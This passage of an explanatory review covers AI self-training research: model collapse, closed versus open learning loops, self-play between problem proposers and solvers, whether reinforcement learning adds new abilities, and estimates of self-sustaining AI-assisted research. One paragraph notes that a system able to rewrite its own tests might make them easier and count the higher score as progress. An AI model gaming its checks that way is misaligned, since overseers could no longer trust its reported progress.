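Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. As Zenil recounts, they found that language models and image generators quickly lost variety when trained on the output of earlier models, and that rare cases disappeared first. Other researchers warned that AI-written material online could spoil the training data of future models.

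Later studies, which Zenil also cites, found that keeping the real data, or adding new material to the old instead of replacing it, can prevent the decline. The four-word example shows why. Suppose each round's 100 examples join a pool that began with 100 real ones, and each new model copies the frequencies in the whole pool. As the pool grows, each round shifts the frequencies less than the last. Even over infinitely many rounds, V loses only about 0.6% of its starting value on average.

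Zenil changed his own conclusion too. In the first version of the paper, he claimed to prove that a model must degenerate if the share of real data in its training approaches zero. The latest version contains a counterexample. Suppose real data make up half of the training data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The share approaches zero, but with large enough samples the model's original error does too, and only a thousandth of it remains after 999 rounds. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, at least half of the original error always remains. Whether the original error disappears in this model depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit. In the latest version, Zenil therefore calls collapse "one possible outcome" of repeatedly replacing the data with finite samples.

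### Evidence from outside the loop

Like Li and colleagues, Zenil thinks a self-training loop can improve with hardly any human data if something independent of the loop determines what counts as success. For example, a program that learns Go by self-play can't change the rules that determine who wins.

He compared closed and open loops in a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, chosen from a list of 11,250. Each rule generates a sequence of zeros and ones. Every loop started with the same eight bits of a sequence, accepted one more bit in each of 14 rounds, and then had to predict 64 further bits.

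| Source of each new bit | Correct predictions | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own best guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where the leading candidates disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the position also reduced the average number of rounds needed to find the rule from seven to about five. All three loops agreed perfectly with the bits they had accepted, so checking only a loop's consistency with itself would not have revealed that it was failing.

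The result is unsurprising given Bayes' rule. Picking one rule out of 11,250 equally likely ones takes about 13.5 bits of information, and the closed loop never received more than eight bits. The experiment is therefore not evidence of a special weakness in language models, and it didn't test any.

Zenil also argues that self-improving systems should search for programs that could have produced their data. From the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, a system might propose the program "keep adding two". That program predicts 10, and the next observation can prove it wrong. In the first version of the paper, Zenil claimed that such a search escapes the data processing inequality. Zenil dropped this claim from the latest version and now argues only that the search can find more of what the data already contain.

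His evidence for the narrower claim is another test on the 48 rules. A small neural network trained only on 16 bits of each sequence predicted the next 64 bits with 54.4% accuracy. Averaging the predictions of every listed rule that fitted the 16 bits gave 74.8%. But the list contained the right rule, while the network started with no knowledge of the rules, so the gap mostly shows the value of a suitable bias. Giving more weight to shorter programs lowered the accuracy of the averaged predictions to 65.4%. Zenil says the network doesn't represent the largest language models, and that a neural network that learned to build and test such programs would meet his requirement.

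Zenil did test 26 existing language models in another way, by comparing them with a close relative of Laplace's rule, which only counts how often each symbol has appeared. A mixture that gave this simple predictor a starting weight of 10% would never fall more than 3.3 bits behind it, by the mixture bound. On their worst sequences of 24 symbols, all 26 models fell further behind than that, the median model by 36.5 bits. Zenil followed six of them for 256 symbols. Three settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits behind, and the other three kept falling further behind. The test treats the models as predictors of bare digits and ignores any probability they give to other text, so it may understate what they can do. Still, none of them had the guarantee that makes universal induction hard to beat, which suggests they could learn more from the data they already have.

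In an open loop, the tests may have to improve along with the system. The rules of chess never need revising, but a system doing science has to decide what to measure and which experiments would expose a mistake. If it can rewrite its own tests, it may make them easier to pass and count the higher score as progress. Zenil thinks preventing this may be harder than producing the proposed improvements.

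### Self-play in language models

A language model can write its own problems as well as solve them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles, which a single model can play in turn: a proposer writes the problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier judges the attempts.

A weak proposer can train a stronger solver because setting a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, the proposer can multiply two primes and ask for the factors. But the difficulty has to suit the solver, which learns nothing from factoring 15 if it can already do that, or from trying a 600-digit number it will never factor.

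Existing systems often fail to keep problems at the right difficulty. Liu and colleagues cite one whose proposer drifted towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged, and two others whose performance peaked early and then declined. They think this happens because the problems stop containing structure the solver can still learn, even while its rewards go up. To test this, they estimated epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues proposed.

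The problems were based on short computer programs. One program doubles every number in a list three times and adds up the lists it produces, so the input [1, 2] becomes [2, 4], [4, 8] and [8, 16], and the output is 6 + 12 + 24 = 42. In some problems, the solver gets the program and an input and has to work out the output. In others, it gets the program and an output and has to find an input that produces it. In the hardest version, it sees only inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

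In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues had three models write problems and trained solvers of various sizes on them. The program-writing task had far more learnable structure than the other two tasks. Larger solvers found more structure up to a point and then less, which Liu and colleagues think is because the largest ones memorised the answers.

In the second experiment, a model with three billion adjustable numbers played against itself for nine rounds. These are the results for the task of finding an input:

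| Round | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Estimated structure (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 49 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.57 | 49 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.73 | 49 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.78 | 163 |
| 5 | −0.36 | 0.85 | 50 |
| 6 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 178 |
| 7 | −0.42 | 0.88 | 181 |
| 8 | −0.46 | 0.91 | 183 |
| 9 | −0.46 | 0.94 | 49 |

The solver's reward rose almost steadily, while the estimated structure fluctuated and ended where it began. Liu and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from rewards alone whether a loop is still making progress. They also say that rewards rose on all three tasks, but the proposer's reward fell on this one, as expected if its problems were becoming too easy.

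The jumps may be an artifact of the method, however. The estimates cluster around two levels, here about 49,000 bits and 160,000 to 183,000. When the task was to write the program, they were always close to either 76,000 or 460,000. The method trains a model on the problems for several passes and takes its estimate from whichever pass gives the shortest total description. A small change in the data could change which pass is used and produce a jump like these. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the problems themselves changed so much.

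Liu and colleagues propose three conditions for continued gains:

- The proposer and verifier must improve along with the solver, so that the problems stay just beyond what it can do.
- The model must grow, or get more time to think, as the problems become richer.
- The system must look for outside information that suits its current level, because a fixed model and a fixed collection of documents eventually run out of new things to teach.

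These conditions are plausible, and the last one fits the earlier results about closed systems. But the experiments don't test any of them, since no run met the conditions and then kept improving. Liu and colleagues call their experiments diagnostic and acknowledge that their approach so far works only where answers are easy to check. They also note that a model can learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with the task.

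### Sharpening or new ability

Even when self-training raises a model's scores, it may only have made the model more consistent at what it could already do. Researchers investigate this by comparing success in one attempt with success in many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, and training greatly improves a model on one but makes it give up the only approach that ever worked on the other:

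| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks ten times better. With 500, the original solves nearly everything and the trained model only half.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on several collections of mathematics problems. The training rewarded solutions whose final answers passed an automatic check. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the original models consistently caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce, and that some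 of the rarer ones were lost.

The main objection is that a model given many attempts can also get the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts, and the advantage appeared early in training. The measure's weakness is that a person or program has to judge the reasoning, which is harder than checking a number.

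Neither result shows that reinforcement learning can never add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method has trouble doing so. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem and training favours the correct ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its solutions are wrong. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will contain no correct solution about 98% of the time. The model therefore learns least from the problems that most require a new approach. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can take a model past this limit.

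A curriculum could work by using easier problems to make a model more reliable at each step of a harder one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, so it will practically never earn a reward. If easier problems first teach it to get each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in about 35% of attempts. Training has only improved abilities the model already had, but the model can now solve a problem that it would not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

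The dispute is therefore about the time claim. A standard language model gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit. By that standard, no training could add an ability. In these papers, a "new ability" means success within some practical number of attempts, so whether training added one can depend on the number the researchers choose.

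### AI-assisted AI research

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. The log n bound on closed systems doesn't apply to this work, because the companies run experiments, collect data, buy chips and employ people. How much each improvement speeds up the next is still uncertain.

Companies' own figures suggest a large effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that one of its models made its staff roughly four times as productive. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. All of these figures are self-reported, and progress may not have increased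 in proportion to the amount of code.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training hardware. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires

r × e × c > 1.

Here c is how much models improve when training methods become more efficient, e is how much research effort grows when models improve, and r is how much training efficiency improves when research effort grows. Each is a ratio of percentage changes. If their product is below one, each advance leads to a smaller advance, and progress slows unless somebody adds people or computers.

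Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. On their scale c is about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself only if e is at least 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product of c and e is then about 0.6, so the loop isn't yet sustaining itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

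This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the loop already exceeds. If research effort has been growing ninefold each year while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 31%. Outsiders can't rule out either case because they don't know how the companies divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI systems.

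Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would halve the cost of training, so efficiency could at most double. Progress would then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other step, just as it stalls for Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code.
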